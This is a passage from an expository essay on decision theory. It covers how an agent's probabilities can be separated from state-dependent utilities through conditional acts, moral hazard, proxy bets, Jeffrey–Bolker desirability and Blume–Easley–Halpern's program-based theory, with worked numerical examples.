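In 1971 R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz proposed a theory of conditional acts, which are defined only on an event. An agent can then compare one act given event A with another act given event B. The woman at the lake could compare two hours of skiing given snow with three hours of sailing given wind. Both interpretations fit all her plans, but she prefers the sailing under the first, at 24 against 12, and the skiing under the second, at 60 against 15.

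The probabilities come from combining events. If A and B don't overlap, then

U(f given A-or-B) = w · U(f given A) + (1 − w) · U(f given B), where w = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose the first interpretation is correct, and measure value in hours of skiing given snow. Three hours of sailing given wind is worth 4. Given that the day will be either snowy or windy, a plan to ski for two hours if it snows and sail for three if it is windy is worth 2⅔. If w is the probability of snow given that the day will be either snowy or windy, then 2⅔ = 2w + 4(1 − w), so w is 2/3, and she thinks snow is twice as likely as wind.

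For this to work, the weights from different pairs of events must fit together. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, show that they may not, even if every combined value lies between the values it combines. In their example, three items have values of 0, 1/2 and 1. The first two together have a value of 1/4, the last two 3/4, and the first and third 3/8. If the items are events, the first two are equally probable and so are the last two, but the first is 5/3 times as probable as the third. They also prove that the weights must fit together when the values are points in a plane, not all on one line, and each combined value lies strictly between the values it combines. Recording the values of two acts on each event can meet this condition, provided the same weights apply to both acts.

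Fishburn's alternative, published in 1973, lets the agent mix acts in known proportions, as Anscombe and Aumann do. The mixtures provide a scale of utility, so the theory doesn't depend on finely graded outcomes such as hours of skiing. But the agent must still compare acts given different events, and Baccelli objects to this for the same reason as before. The woman can choose among plans once she knows that it will snow, or once she knows that it will be windy, but she never gets to choose between skiing when snow is certain and sailing when wind is certain.

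### Actions that change the odds

An agent can actually face such a choice if it has some influence over which state occurs. Economists call this moral hazard and usually try to exclude it. In an example from Jacques Drèze, an archer who will get $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, so we can learn little from his bets about how good a shot he thinks he is. But from 1961 on, Drèze used such influence to identify beliefs.

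Suppose, for example, that the archer thinks he will hit the target with probability 0.6 if he shoots quickly and 0.9 if he shoots carefully. His utility is proportional to the money he receives, but a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss as after a hit. The example starts with a bet on a quick shot and a bet on a careful shot that he likes equally well.

- Add $15 for a hit to the first bet. To keep him indifferent, we must add $10 for a hit to the second, since 0.6 × 15 = 0.9 × 10.
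- Add $10 for a miss to the first bet. We must now add $40 for a miss to the second, since 0.4 × 10 = 0.1 × 40.

Each comparison involves money in only one state, so the value of a dollar in that state cancels out. We learn that taking care multiplies the probability of a hit by 1.5 and that of a miss by 0.25. If h is the probability that a quick shot hits, the probabilities for a careful shot must add up to 1:

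1.5h + 0.25(1 − h) = 1, so h = 0.6.

This calculation allows taking care to require a fixed amount of effort from the archer, but not to change how much he values money. *Expected Utility in 3D* shows what can happen when an act does change how much an agent values money. In Baccelli's example, one act pays 49, 25 and 1 in three states, and another pays 2, 2 and 32. An agent whose utility equals the payoff, and who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, finds the first act as good as 25 for sure and the second as good as 8 for sure. Another agent believes the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 if it chooses the first act, and 0, 1/2 and 1/2 if it chooses the second. Its utility is √x with the first act and log₂ x with the second. It finds the acts as good as the same sure amounts.

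One can extend the example to all other acts. The second agent then satisfies Savage's axioms and behaves exactly like the first, although it believes that its choices influence the state. Influence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that we can identify an agent's beliefs.

Many agents also lack the influence the method requires. Mr. Smith has no effect on whether the operation succeeds, and nobody can change the probability of something that has already happened.

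### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses only bets but adds a second variable to the states. In his example, Guillain–Barré syndrome has paralyzed a man, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, this would imply that she thinks he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. In Tsakas's 2022 version, she actually thinks he has a 10 percent chance, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. She would also report 90 percent if we paid her for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty proportional to the square of the error.

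Now suppose that the husband enters a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Which one he gets is the proxy. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got.
- Some result of the proxy, or some set of results, is uninformative. If she learns only that the result is in that set, she keeps her original belief about his recovery. Here the set contains just the placebo.
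- She believes the announced odds of getting the drug.
- She thinks that the drug affects his chances, so her probability that he got it depends on whether he recovers.

The first condition lets us learn her beliefs about the treatment from bets that count only if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 if he got the drug and winning $100 if a spinner stops in a region covering 80 percent of the dial. Money has the same value to her in both bets, so her probability that he got the drug, given that he recovers, is 0.8. We then do the same with bets that count only if he stays paralyzed. We never compare a prize in one state with a prize in another, so the prizes can be state-tied.

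| Probability | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, given that he recovers | 0.80 | Her bets that count only if he recovers |
| Drug, given that he stays paralyzed | 0.40 | Her bets that count only if he stays paralyzed |
| Drug | 0.50 | The announced odds, on the assumption that she believes them |
| Recovery, before she knows the treatment | 0.25 | The solution of 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5 |
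| Recovery and placebo | 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.20 |
| Recovery, given the placebo | 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.50 |
| Recovery, without the trial | 0.10 | The assumption that the placebo changes nothing |

With more states, there is one such equation for each value of the proxy. These equations have a unique solution only if none of her conditional distributions for the proxy is a weighted sum of the others, so the proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states.

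Tsakas compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics. We still need an untestable assumption, but we can look for a proxy that makes it plausible. If we suspect that a placebo might itself help the husband, we could use a gene that half of all men carry and that is related to recovery. Learning whether he has the gene would change her belief either way, so the uninformative set has to contain both results. Her original belief is then the one she holds before she learns this. The same numbers would give 0.25 instead of 0.10.

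The result depends on what the wife believes about the chance of getting the drug. If she privately thinks it is 0.6, the same bets imply that her original belief was 0.25, not 0.10. Tsakas uses another proxy to show that announcing the odds correctly also takes care. The wife hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, but the doctor may be an expert or a charlatan. Charlatans predict recovery half the time regardless of the facts, while experts predict it for 80 percent of the patients who will recover and 20 percent of those who won't.

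If we tell her only that half of all doctors are experts, her probability that this one is an expert depends on the belief we are trying to measure. It is about 0.34 if she originally gave recovery a 10 percent chance and about 0.60 if she gave it 90 percent. Tsakas solves this by telling her that half of the favorable predictions came from experts.

His calculation also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. If she doesn't, he proposes measuring her bias in separate tests and correcting for it. For example, if she underreacts to evidence so much that her odds for the drug are the square root of what they should be, her answers imply an original belief of about 4 percent instead of 10.

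Her choices can test some of the conditions. If her attitude to risk, given that her husband recovers, depends on which treatment he got, she cares about the treatment. But none of her choices can rule out that she values every dollar twice as much if he got the drug.

Jay Lu's related 2019 method uses observations of many decisions that the agent makes after receiving independent signals. According to Tsakas, Lu estimates the overall probability of each signal from how often the agent makes each choice. The probabilities of the signals given each state are either known in advance or inferred from the data. The method suits repeated decisions such as loan approvals, but not a single event such as the husband's recovery.

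### Impossible choices and impossible acts

Economists who accept only choices as evidence will reject hypothetical lotteries and conditional acts. But constant acts are no easier to observe, since nobody can offer the cook a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. According to Baccelli, Savage's approach involves impossible options, while Karni and Schmeidler's involves options that are each possible but that nobody could actually choose between.

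Savage must also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. He wrote to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along. With hypothetical lotteries, we can test the assumption by checking whether the agent is indifferent between having $50 in one state and having $50 in another.

This reply removes a supposed advantage of constant acts, but hypothetical preferences still aren't choices. An observer has to rely on the agent's reports and on its ability to suppose what it is asked to suppose.

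Baccelli argued in 2015 that if an agent can't influence the events in question, economists must either stop trying to identify its beliefs or relax the principle of revealed preference, which requires every statement about preferences to correspond to one about choices. He thought they could not give up on beliefs, because too many economic results depend on them, including results that assume that several people start with the same probabilities. He also described an agent whose utility for an amount x is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. Its preferences under these events have so little in common that he knew of no way to extract probabilities from its ordinary choices.

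Nau thinks we cannot infer true probabilities from preferences over material outcomes. According to Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Nau would treat true probabilities as a basic concept that people reveal only in unsupported verbal reports. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only if the agent can influence the states.

Baccelli now rejects that claim. He argues that influence is not necessary, though it may be sufficient under certain assumptions, and that the problem is less severe for agents that do not maximize expected utility. He thinks this makes the problem more complex but no less embarrassing for the principle of revealed preference. For agents that do maximize expected utility, ordinary choices among acts are still consistent with any positive probabilities.

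### Questioning a system repeatedly

Some of these obstacles are smaller if the agent is a system that an experimenter can reset, question many times and place in altered situations. For example, the experimenter can take an egg from a carton in which half the eggs are good, instead of asking the system to suppose that the egg has an even chance of being good. If the system can also choose the carton, it makes real choices between options with different odds. If one carton has only good eggs and the other only rotten ones, even a comparison between conditional acts becomes a real choice.

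All of these actions change the odds, so the system must value an omelet the same way whichever carton it chose. The experimenter can use the cartons to measure utilities, then find the probabilities by dividing the contributions found when the system acts on an egg of unknown origin by those utilities. This is much harder for a unique event, such as the one involving Mrs. Smith, because there is no set of similar cases with known odds. Asking the system to suppose the odds is easier and works for any event, but it yields only answers to questions, not actual choices. The experimenter can at least check whether those answers satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions across different odds.

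The proxy method requires less staging and also works for facts that are already settled. The experimenter can choose the proxy at random with the announced odds and let the system observe many earlier draws, so that it has reason to believe those odds. Lu's method also becomes practical, because the experimenter can collect many decisions from the same starting point. If the system learned between questions, its beliefs could change during the measurement.

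Resetting also allows a partial test of the assumption that the placebo changes nothing. We can compare runs where nobody mentions the trial with runs where the system learns that the patient got the placebo. If it ranks ordinary bets on his recovery differently in the two cases, either its belief or its utilities have changed, and the placebo can't serve as the uninformative result.

The experimenter can also measure the same belief with several unrelated proxies. If the results differ by more than the measurement error, at least one proxy violates an assumption. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because a system that distrusts all announced odds in the same way could give the same wrong answer every time.

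## Preferences over propositions instead of acts

The woman at the lake compares skiing given snow with sailing given wind, and neither option is an act in Savage's sense. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey based a theory on such comparisons in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His agent ranks propositions, such as "it snows and I ski for two hours", and prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. In this theory, an act is a proposition the agent can make true, such as "I break the egg into the bowl".

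Jeffrey's theory doesn't build acts by attaching outcomes to states, so it needs neither constant acts nor cut-and-paste. The agent ranks only propositions it considers possible, which excludes "the egg is rotten and I get a six-egg omelet." Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, adds that some gambles are causally impossible even though each of their outcomes is possible. Savage's agent may have to rank an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss can't determine the weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions using its actual beliefs about what causes what.

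### Desirability

A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely the worlds in which it is true. Its desirability is the agent's expected utility given that it is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = (P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The first cook, for example, is 90 percent sure that the sixth egg is good, whatever she does with it. Suppose she also thinks that she will use the bowl with probability 0.6, use the saucer with probability 0.3 and throw the egg away with probability 0.1. With her original utilities, "I break the egg into the bowl" has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, the same as the expected utility of that act. "The egg is good" also has a desirability, which depends on what she expects to do and equals 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.2. The desirability of "the egg is rotten" is 2.1.

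"The egg is good or rotten" is certain to be true, and its desirability is 8.49. We get this number whether we average over the condition of the egg or over the three acts. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks every theory of rational choice must have it. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, and people seldom describe decisions that fully. For example, Savage counted a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome, but Broome points out that its value depends on how likely the swimmer is to get a cramp, and the value of a swim with a cramp depends on how likely she is to drown. Jeffrey's theory does not require any proposition to be a final outcome.

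Ranking propositions also distinguishes the two cooks, who ranked all nine acts alike. The first would rather learn that she threw away a rotten egg than a good one (6 against 5). The second would rather learn that he threw away a good egg than a rotten one (9 against 1.2).

### The axioms

Jeffrey's theory got its representation theorem from the mathematician Ethan Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*. The theorem has three conditions on the set of propositions:

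- It is a Boolean algebra. If it contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B".
- It is complete. For any collection of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, it contains the proposition that one of them is true.
- It is atomless. Every possible proposition divides into two smaller possible ones, so there is no smallest non-empty element.

The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the impossible proposition, and its ranking satisfies four axioms:

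- Ordering. The ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity. Suppose that a sequence of propositions grows or shrinks toward A, and that A ranks strictly between B and C. From some point on, every proposition in the sequence also ranks strictly between B and C.
- Averaging. Let A and B be incompatible. If A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ∼ B, then A ∼ (A or B) ∼ B.
- Impartiality. Let A, B and C be mutually incompatible, with A ∼ B but not A ∼ C. If (A or C) ∼ (B or C), then (A or D) ∼ (B or D) for every D incompatible with both A and B.

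Averaging means that learning one of two things is true can't be better news than the better of them or worse news than the worse. Broome considers this much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which covers mixtures in any proportions, while averaging covers only mixtures in proportion to the probabilities the propositions already have. Averaging also rules out propositions with probability zero. If A ≻ B and B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, but averaging requires it to be less desirable.

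The Impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose that A and B both have desirability 0, and that C has desirability 1 and probability 0.2. If A also has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 0.5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability 0.4. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations exactly when A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires the test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use. This justification already assumes that the agent averages by probability, which the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted this, writing "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*). Broome replies that Savage's P4 has the same problem, since the reason for expecting bets to reveal probabilities also comes from expected-utility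 theory.

### From the ranking to numbers

Bolker later described part of his proof without technicalities, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. Let V(A) = P(A) · des(A), and for any level of desirability x let

J(x, A) = x · P(A) − V(A).

J(x, A) is the amount by which the desirability of A falls short of the level x, multiplied by the probability of A. It is negative if the desirability of A is above x, and zero if the two are equal. If A and B are incompatible, J(x, A or B) = J(x, A) + J(x, B).

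In a version of Mr. Smith's case, he thinks his wife is equally likely to survive the operation or die, and he assigns these outcomes desirabilities of 1 and −1. He doesn't care about anything else, including the tosses of a coin, which divide each possibility as finely as we like. Weighted by probability, her survival exceeds level 0 by 0.5 and her death falls short of it by 0.5. These amounts cancel, so "she survives or dies" has desirability 0. At level 1/3, the weighted excess is 1/3 and the weighted shortfall is 2/3. The excess offsets only half of the shortfall, so "she survives, or she dies and the coin lands heads" has desirability 1/3.

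The proof has to derive the numbers from the ranking. Each proposition marks a level in the ranking. If A is above a given level, B is below it, and "A or B" is at it, then A's excess must cancel B's shortfall. Comparing propositions this way at each level yields a function J for any ranking that satisfies ordering, averaging and continuity.

Such a ranking may still not fit Jeffrey's formula, because the shortfalls at different levels need not be related. Bolker proved that impartiality holds exactly when the shortfalls all lie in a two-dimensional space, so that those at any level are a sum of multiples of those at two others. We can then write J as x · P(A) − V(A), and the desirability of A is V(A)/P(A).

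### Two sets of beliefs behind one ranking

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability, but Bolker's usually doesn't. Here are two interpretations of Mr. Smith's preferences.

| Proposition | Probability, first interpretation | Desirability, first interpretation | Probability, second interpretation | Desirability, second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She survives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
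| She survives, or she dies and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| She survives or dies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She dies, or she survives and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| She dies | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both interpretations put the propositions in the same order. On the first, Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely to survive as to die, and that her death would be as bad as her survival would be good. On the second, he thinks she is three times as likely to survive as to die, but that her death would be three times as bad as her survival would be good.

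To get from one interpretation to another, set the desirability of the certain proposition to 0 and choose a number c. Then let

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · des(A)) and des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + c · des(A)).

The table uses c = 0.5. The product of probability and desirability is the same as before. P′ equals P + cV, so it adds up over incompatible propositions, and it gives the certain proposition probability 1 because V is zero there. The order of the desirabilities doesn't change, provided that 1 + c · des(A) is positive for every A. In Mr. Smith's case, c can be anything strictly between −1 and 1, so his wife's chance of surviving can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

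Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which he restated for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), implies that there is no other freedom except in choosing the zero and unit of desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that two interpretations can even disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. On the first, Mr. Smith assigns probability 0.25 to his wife surviving and the coin landing heads, and 0.5 to her dying. On the second, he assigns them 0.375 and 0.25.

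This is still much less freedom than in an additive representation, where any positive probabilities fit, because only one number, c, is undetermined. Propositions with desirability 0, such as "the coin lands heads", have the same probability on every interpretation. The first cook's preferences also restrict her probability that the egg is good. If nothing she cares about is better or worse than the six combinations in Savage's table, that probability must be between about 0.48 and 0.98.

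### What fixes the probability

The probability is unique if desirability has no upper and no lower limit. Suppose Mr. Smith's ranking also included something with desirability 10 and something with desirability −10, however improbable. Then c would have to be between −0.1 and 0.1, and his wife's chance of surviving between 0.45 and 0.55. With desirabilities of 1,000 and −1,000, her chance would have to be between 0.4995 and 0.5005. With no limit in either direction, c must be 0 and her chance must be 0.5.

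Broome explains that having no limit in one direction isn't enough, because a suitable c can turn a scale with no upper limit into one that has a limit. Such a scale therefore need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. He also finds it unclear what is special about preferences with no limit in either direction. They can't include a best or a worst proposition, but other preferences can lack these too.

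Most decision theories exclude unlimited utilities because of the St. Petersburg paradox. A gamble that offers prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, has infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's agent need not rank this gamble. If it gives the prizes probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, they contribute only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 to expected utility, and the theory doesn't let anyone assign them other probabilities. Joyce still considers the paradox a compelling reason for rational preferences to be limited, and expects that probabilities in Jeffrey's theory will usually not be unique.

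Joyce's own solution is to add a second ranking, in which the agent compares propositions by how confident it is that they are true. This confidence ranking satisfies axioms much like those Savage derived for his ranking of events, plus a continuity condition from the mathematician C. Villegas, and any possible proposition divides into less probable ones. These conditions already determine a unique probability. Two more conditions connect the rankings:

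- A proposition is as improbable as a contradiction exactly when, for some proposition that isn't equally desirable, adding it as an alternative makes no difference to desirability.
- Suppose that X is at least as desirable as Y, that Z is better than both and incompatible with both, and that "X or Z" is nevertheless worse than "Y or Z". Then X must be at least as probable as Y, since X lowers the average more. A mirror-image rule applies when Z is worse than both.

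When the two rankings fit together, a single probability and a desirability function represent both, and one comparison is enough to find c. If Mr. Smith considers his wife's survival as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses, its probability is 0.75. We started with a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, so c = (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 1) = 0.5, and the second interpretation is correct.

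We can also determine c with an assumption about causes. On one interpretation that fits the first cook's ranking, she thinks the egg has an even chance of being good overall, but a 7 percent chance if she breaks it into the bowl, 66 percent if she uses the saucer and 92 percent if she throws it away. If we assume she thinks the egg's condition doesn't depend on what she does, we can reject this interpretation and every other one except the original, on which she gives the egg a 90 percent chance of being good.

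Anyone who thinks preferences are the only evidence of belief will consider both additions illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey. Joyce replies that beliefs need not show up in preferences. If they had to, Mr. Smith could hold a definite opinion about his wife's chances only if he felt more strongly about good and bad things in general. Even a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can think some events unlikely.

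Joyce also argues that other theories achieve uniqueness only by adding implausible options. For any two events X and Y, they need a pair of options where the first is exactly as good if X occurs as the second is if Y occurs, and exactly as good if X doesn't occur as the second is if Y doesn't. Savage's constant acts supply such pairs. Richard Bradley obtained a unique probability by adding conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B" to Jeffrey's algebra, but Joyce objects that this too requires an unrealistic supply of equally desirable propositions.

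### An agent that is part of its world

Jeffrey's framework may suit an agent that regards itself as a physical system among others. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) proposes two requirements for describing such an agent. Richness requires the description to cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to include only events the agent considers possible.

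Savage's framework faces two objections. It cannot represent the agent's probability that it will choose a particular act, because states describe only what lies outside the agent's control. It also forces the agent to rank acts it considers absurd, such as one that starts a nuclear war if it rains. In Jeffrey's framework, "I will pick up the pen" and "I will be confident of rain tomorrow" are propositions like any other, so the agent can assign them probabilities, and it never has to rank anything it considers impossible.

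Austerity makes it hard to consider what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and learns the contents of both after each choice. Once it knows it has entered the empty room, "I enter the other room" is impossible and drops out of the ranking. Herrmann and colleagues reply that "I should have chosen the other room" is often useful only as a lesson for similar choices later, and the agent can learn that lesson without ranking the impossible proposition. They concede that not every use of such reasoning fits this account. The same difficulty can arise before a choice. If the agent is certain that it will enter one room, it can no longer compare the two, so it must give each option it is considering a nonzero probability.

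### Beliefs about one's own acts

The richness requirement assumes that an agent can have a probability for an act while deciding whether to perform it. Wolfgang Spohn called this absurd in 1977, because the agent can perform the act or not as it pleases. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, reports that Spohn extended the objection to outcomes that depend on the act. If an archer thinks he will hit the target with probability 0.6 if he shoots quickly, 0.9 if he shoots carefully, and 0.8 overall, then he must give a careful shot a probability of 2/3, because 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.8. So if he can have no probability for how he will shoot, he can have no overall probability for hitting the target either.

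Elliott disagrees with Spohn and thinks people can have probabilities for their own choices while making them. He knows that he usually chooses a drink with caffeine, so he can be confident, even while deciding, that he will do so again. If he had no such probabilities while deciding, he would have a probability today for tomorrow's drink, lose it at the moment of choice and regain it a moment later. No standard rule for updating beliefs allows this. He is more open to the idea that people can't or shouldn't consult these probabilities while deliberating. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek also rebuts the main arguments against having such probabilities and suggests many theoretical uses for them.

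If Elliott is right, Savage's probabilities leave out a large part of what an agent believes. Each of Savage's states is compatible with performing an act and with not performing it, so no set of states corresponds to "I perform it". The same is true of "I will eat dinner tomorrow", if that depends on what the agent does. The gap remains even if states may depend on acts, as long as some state is compatible with two acts. Elliott finds the same gap in Luce and Krantz's theory of conditional acts and in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem.

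This supports the requirement of richness, but Elliott doesn't conclude that Jeffrey's theorem can replace Savage's. He objects, among other things, that the algebra need not match the propositions the agent has beliefs about. A small algebra may leave out some of them. An algebra of all sets of possible worlds would contain propositions that no agent has considered, and it would have indivisible elements unless the agent gave them all probability zero. One could reply that an agent has a degree of belief in a proposition exactly when it has preferences about it. Elliott thinks this may be true but would need a separate argument.

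### Dividing propositions without end

An agent that can entertain only finitely many propositions cannot have an atomless algebra, and without one, its ranking of them may reveal very little. If Mr. Smith compared only "she survives", "she dies" and "she survives or dies", any positive probabilities would fit his ranking, and so would many pairs of desirabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the same defense that Savage gave for P6, which is to add coin tosses. For agents whose opinions are incomplete, Joyce requires only that their rankings can be extended to complete ones that satisfy the axioms. Different extensions may have different probabilities, so we learn only a range. An observer can narrow the range by asking about more coin tosses, but c remains undetermined unless the agent also compares propositions by how likely they are.

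The algebra also excludes some propositions that an agent can easily consider. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues gives the example of physical constants. If a constant could be any real number in some range, each exact value may have probability zero without being impossible. But only the impossible proposition has probability zero in the algebra, so "the constant is exactly this number" can't be a separate proposition in it. This conflicts with Herrmann and colleagues' richness requirement. A defender can reply that no measurement distinguishes an exact value from a very narrow range, and the algebra includes the ranges.

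Completeness also requires infinite combinations, which Gaifman and Liu removed from Savage's theorem. Another commenter proposes dropping Bolker's conditions and taking the laws of probability and the formula for desirability as axioms. This avoids the infinite algebra, but it assumes the probabilities and desirabilities instead of deriving them from the agent's preferences.

### Rankings and choices

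In Savage's theory, preferring one available act to another is being disposed to choose it. In Jeffrey's, preferences rank propositions, considered as pieces of news. Elliott thinks this removes much of the appeal of representation theorems for philosophers who hope to explain beliefs and desires in terms of behavior, since a ranking of news is itself a state of mind. It is obvious that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, but much less obvious that they assign every proposition a value equal to the average value of the ways it could be true.

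Even a choice between two acts may not reveal which one the agent would rather learn it will perform. Broome's example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think very much alike.

| | Your twin acts nice | Your twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | You get 5 | You get 0 |
| You act nasty | You get 7 | You get 1 |

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that your twin will act as you do. "I act nice" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nice would be good news about what your twin will do, but it wouldn't influence her, and acting nasty gets you more whatever she does. Causal decision theorists therefore recommend acting nasty. If you follow that advice, an observer who infers from your choice that you find "I act nasty" more desirable will be wrong.

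Broome grants that this may be a serious objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but not, he thinks, to the theory as an account of how good various possibilities would be. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, uses Jeffrey's formula for desires but replaces the ordinary conditional probabilities with the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it performs the act. Herrmann and colleagues similarly separate the framework, which describes beliefs and desires, from the rule for choosing. These replies protect the theory of desirability, but they mean an observer needs to know which rule the agent follows before inferring anything from its choices.

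Savage's ranking is hard to observe for a different reason, since it includes impossible acts. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it considers possible. An experimenter can turn some of these into real options, as with the cartons of good and rotten eggs, but can learn how the agent ranks the rest only from its reports.

Elliott's last complaint is that the few theorems for rankings of propositions nearly all concern ideally rational agents, whereas Savage's framework has many variants for agents that don't maximize expected utility. In the discussion under their post, Herrmann and colleagues suggested weakening the axioms while keeping propositions as the objects of preference, as Bradley has done for agents with incomplete attitudes. They knew of no comparable theory for a single agent with cyclic preferences.

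## Acts as programs with no outcomes given in advance

Savage's agent ranks functions from states to outcomes, and Jeffrey's ranks propositions. In both theories, the theorist chooses these states, outcomes or propositions beforehand. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, instead start from options as people describe them and treat these as short computer programs, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of it, and otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". The agent ranks the programs, and the theorist constructs the states, outcomes, probability and utility from that ranking.

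### The language

A test is a yes-or-no statement about the world, such as "the sixth egg is good". The language has finitely many basic tests, plus those formed from them with "and" and "not". It also has finitely many primitive actions, such as "break the egg into the bowl". Each primitive action is a program, and so is "if t then a else b" whenever t is a test and a and b are programs. A second version of the language adds random choices, such as "do a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise".

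An atom assigns true or false to each basic test, so n basic tests give 2ⁿ atoms. The agent also has a set of tests it takes for granted, which Blume and colleagues call a theory. Atoms that contradict the theory are excluded.

Without random choices, a program selects one primitive action for each atom. Savage's cook has one test, and therefore two atoms, and three actions, so he has 3 × 3 = 9 different programs, which match the nine acts that cut-and-paste generates. No program makes a six-egg omelet from a rotten egg, because none of his three actions does. He can still carry out only three of the nine programs, but the theorem also covers an agent that ranks only some of them.

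### Constructing states and outcomes

The main axiom is the cancellation condition for additive representations, with atoms as states and primitive actions as outcomes. A complete ranking of programs satisfies it if and only if it ranks them by expected utility for some finite sets of states and outcomes, some reading of each program as a function from states to outcomes, and some probability on the states and utility on the outcomes.

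The proof first treats each action as an outcome. Cancellation then gives an additive representation, in which V(δ, a) is what action a contributes to a program's value when atom δ is true. Next, Blume and colleagues replace the action with the pair (δ, a), which we can read as "I did a when δ was true". As before, dividing the contributions by any positive probabilities for the atoms gives the utilities.

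Their example with one test and two actions shows how much this leaves open. Let the test be "a guest is coming to breakfast" and the actions "make an omelet" and "make porridge". From best to worst, the agent ranks the programs as follows:

1. Make an omelet.
2. If a guest is coming, make an omelet, else make porridge.
3. If a guest is coming, make porridge, else make an omelet.
4. Make porridge.

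Suppose porridge contributes 0 in either state and an omelet contributes 2 if a guest comes and 1 if not. The four programs are then worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two interpretations give these values.

| | Guest | No guest |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of an omelet | 2 | 1 |
| Probability, first interpretation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility of an omelet, first interpretation | 3 | 3 |
| Probability, second interpretation | 1/4 | 3/4 |
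| Utility of an omelet, second interpretation | 8 | 4/3 |

On the first interpretation, an omelet is the same outcome in both states, and the ranking shows that the agent thinks a guest is more likely than not. On the second, an omelet with a guest and an omelet alone are different outcomes, and the agent thinks a guest is unlikely but cares six times as much about the meal if one comes.

The proof uses outcomes of the second kind. Each constructed outcome includes the atom in which it occurs, so every outcome is state-tied and, with two or more atoms, no program is a constant act. An agent that makes an omelet in both states brings about two different outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't need constant acts, but it determines the probabilities no better than an additive representation does.

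The constructed outcomes may also have no meaning outside the model. An outcome such as "I made an omelet when a guest came" only repeats what the agent did and when, not what it wanted from doing so. Blume and colleagues accept this. They think talk of beliefs and desires makes sense for such an agent only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

The theorem also covers agents that can't compare all programs, if we strengthen cancellation slightly. Suppose an agent has no tests and two actions that it can't compare. With one state and one utility function, each action would have a single expected utility, so the two would be comparable. Blume and colleagues therefore let a state include a way of completing the agent's ranking, as if the agent were uncertain about its own tastes as well as about the world. The agent prefers one program to another only when the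 first has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a certain set. Learning a test result and settling a comparison then both amount to updating these distributions on new information.

### When the outcomes are given

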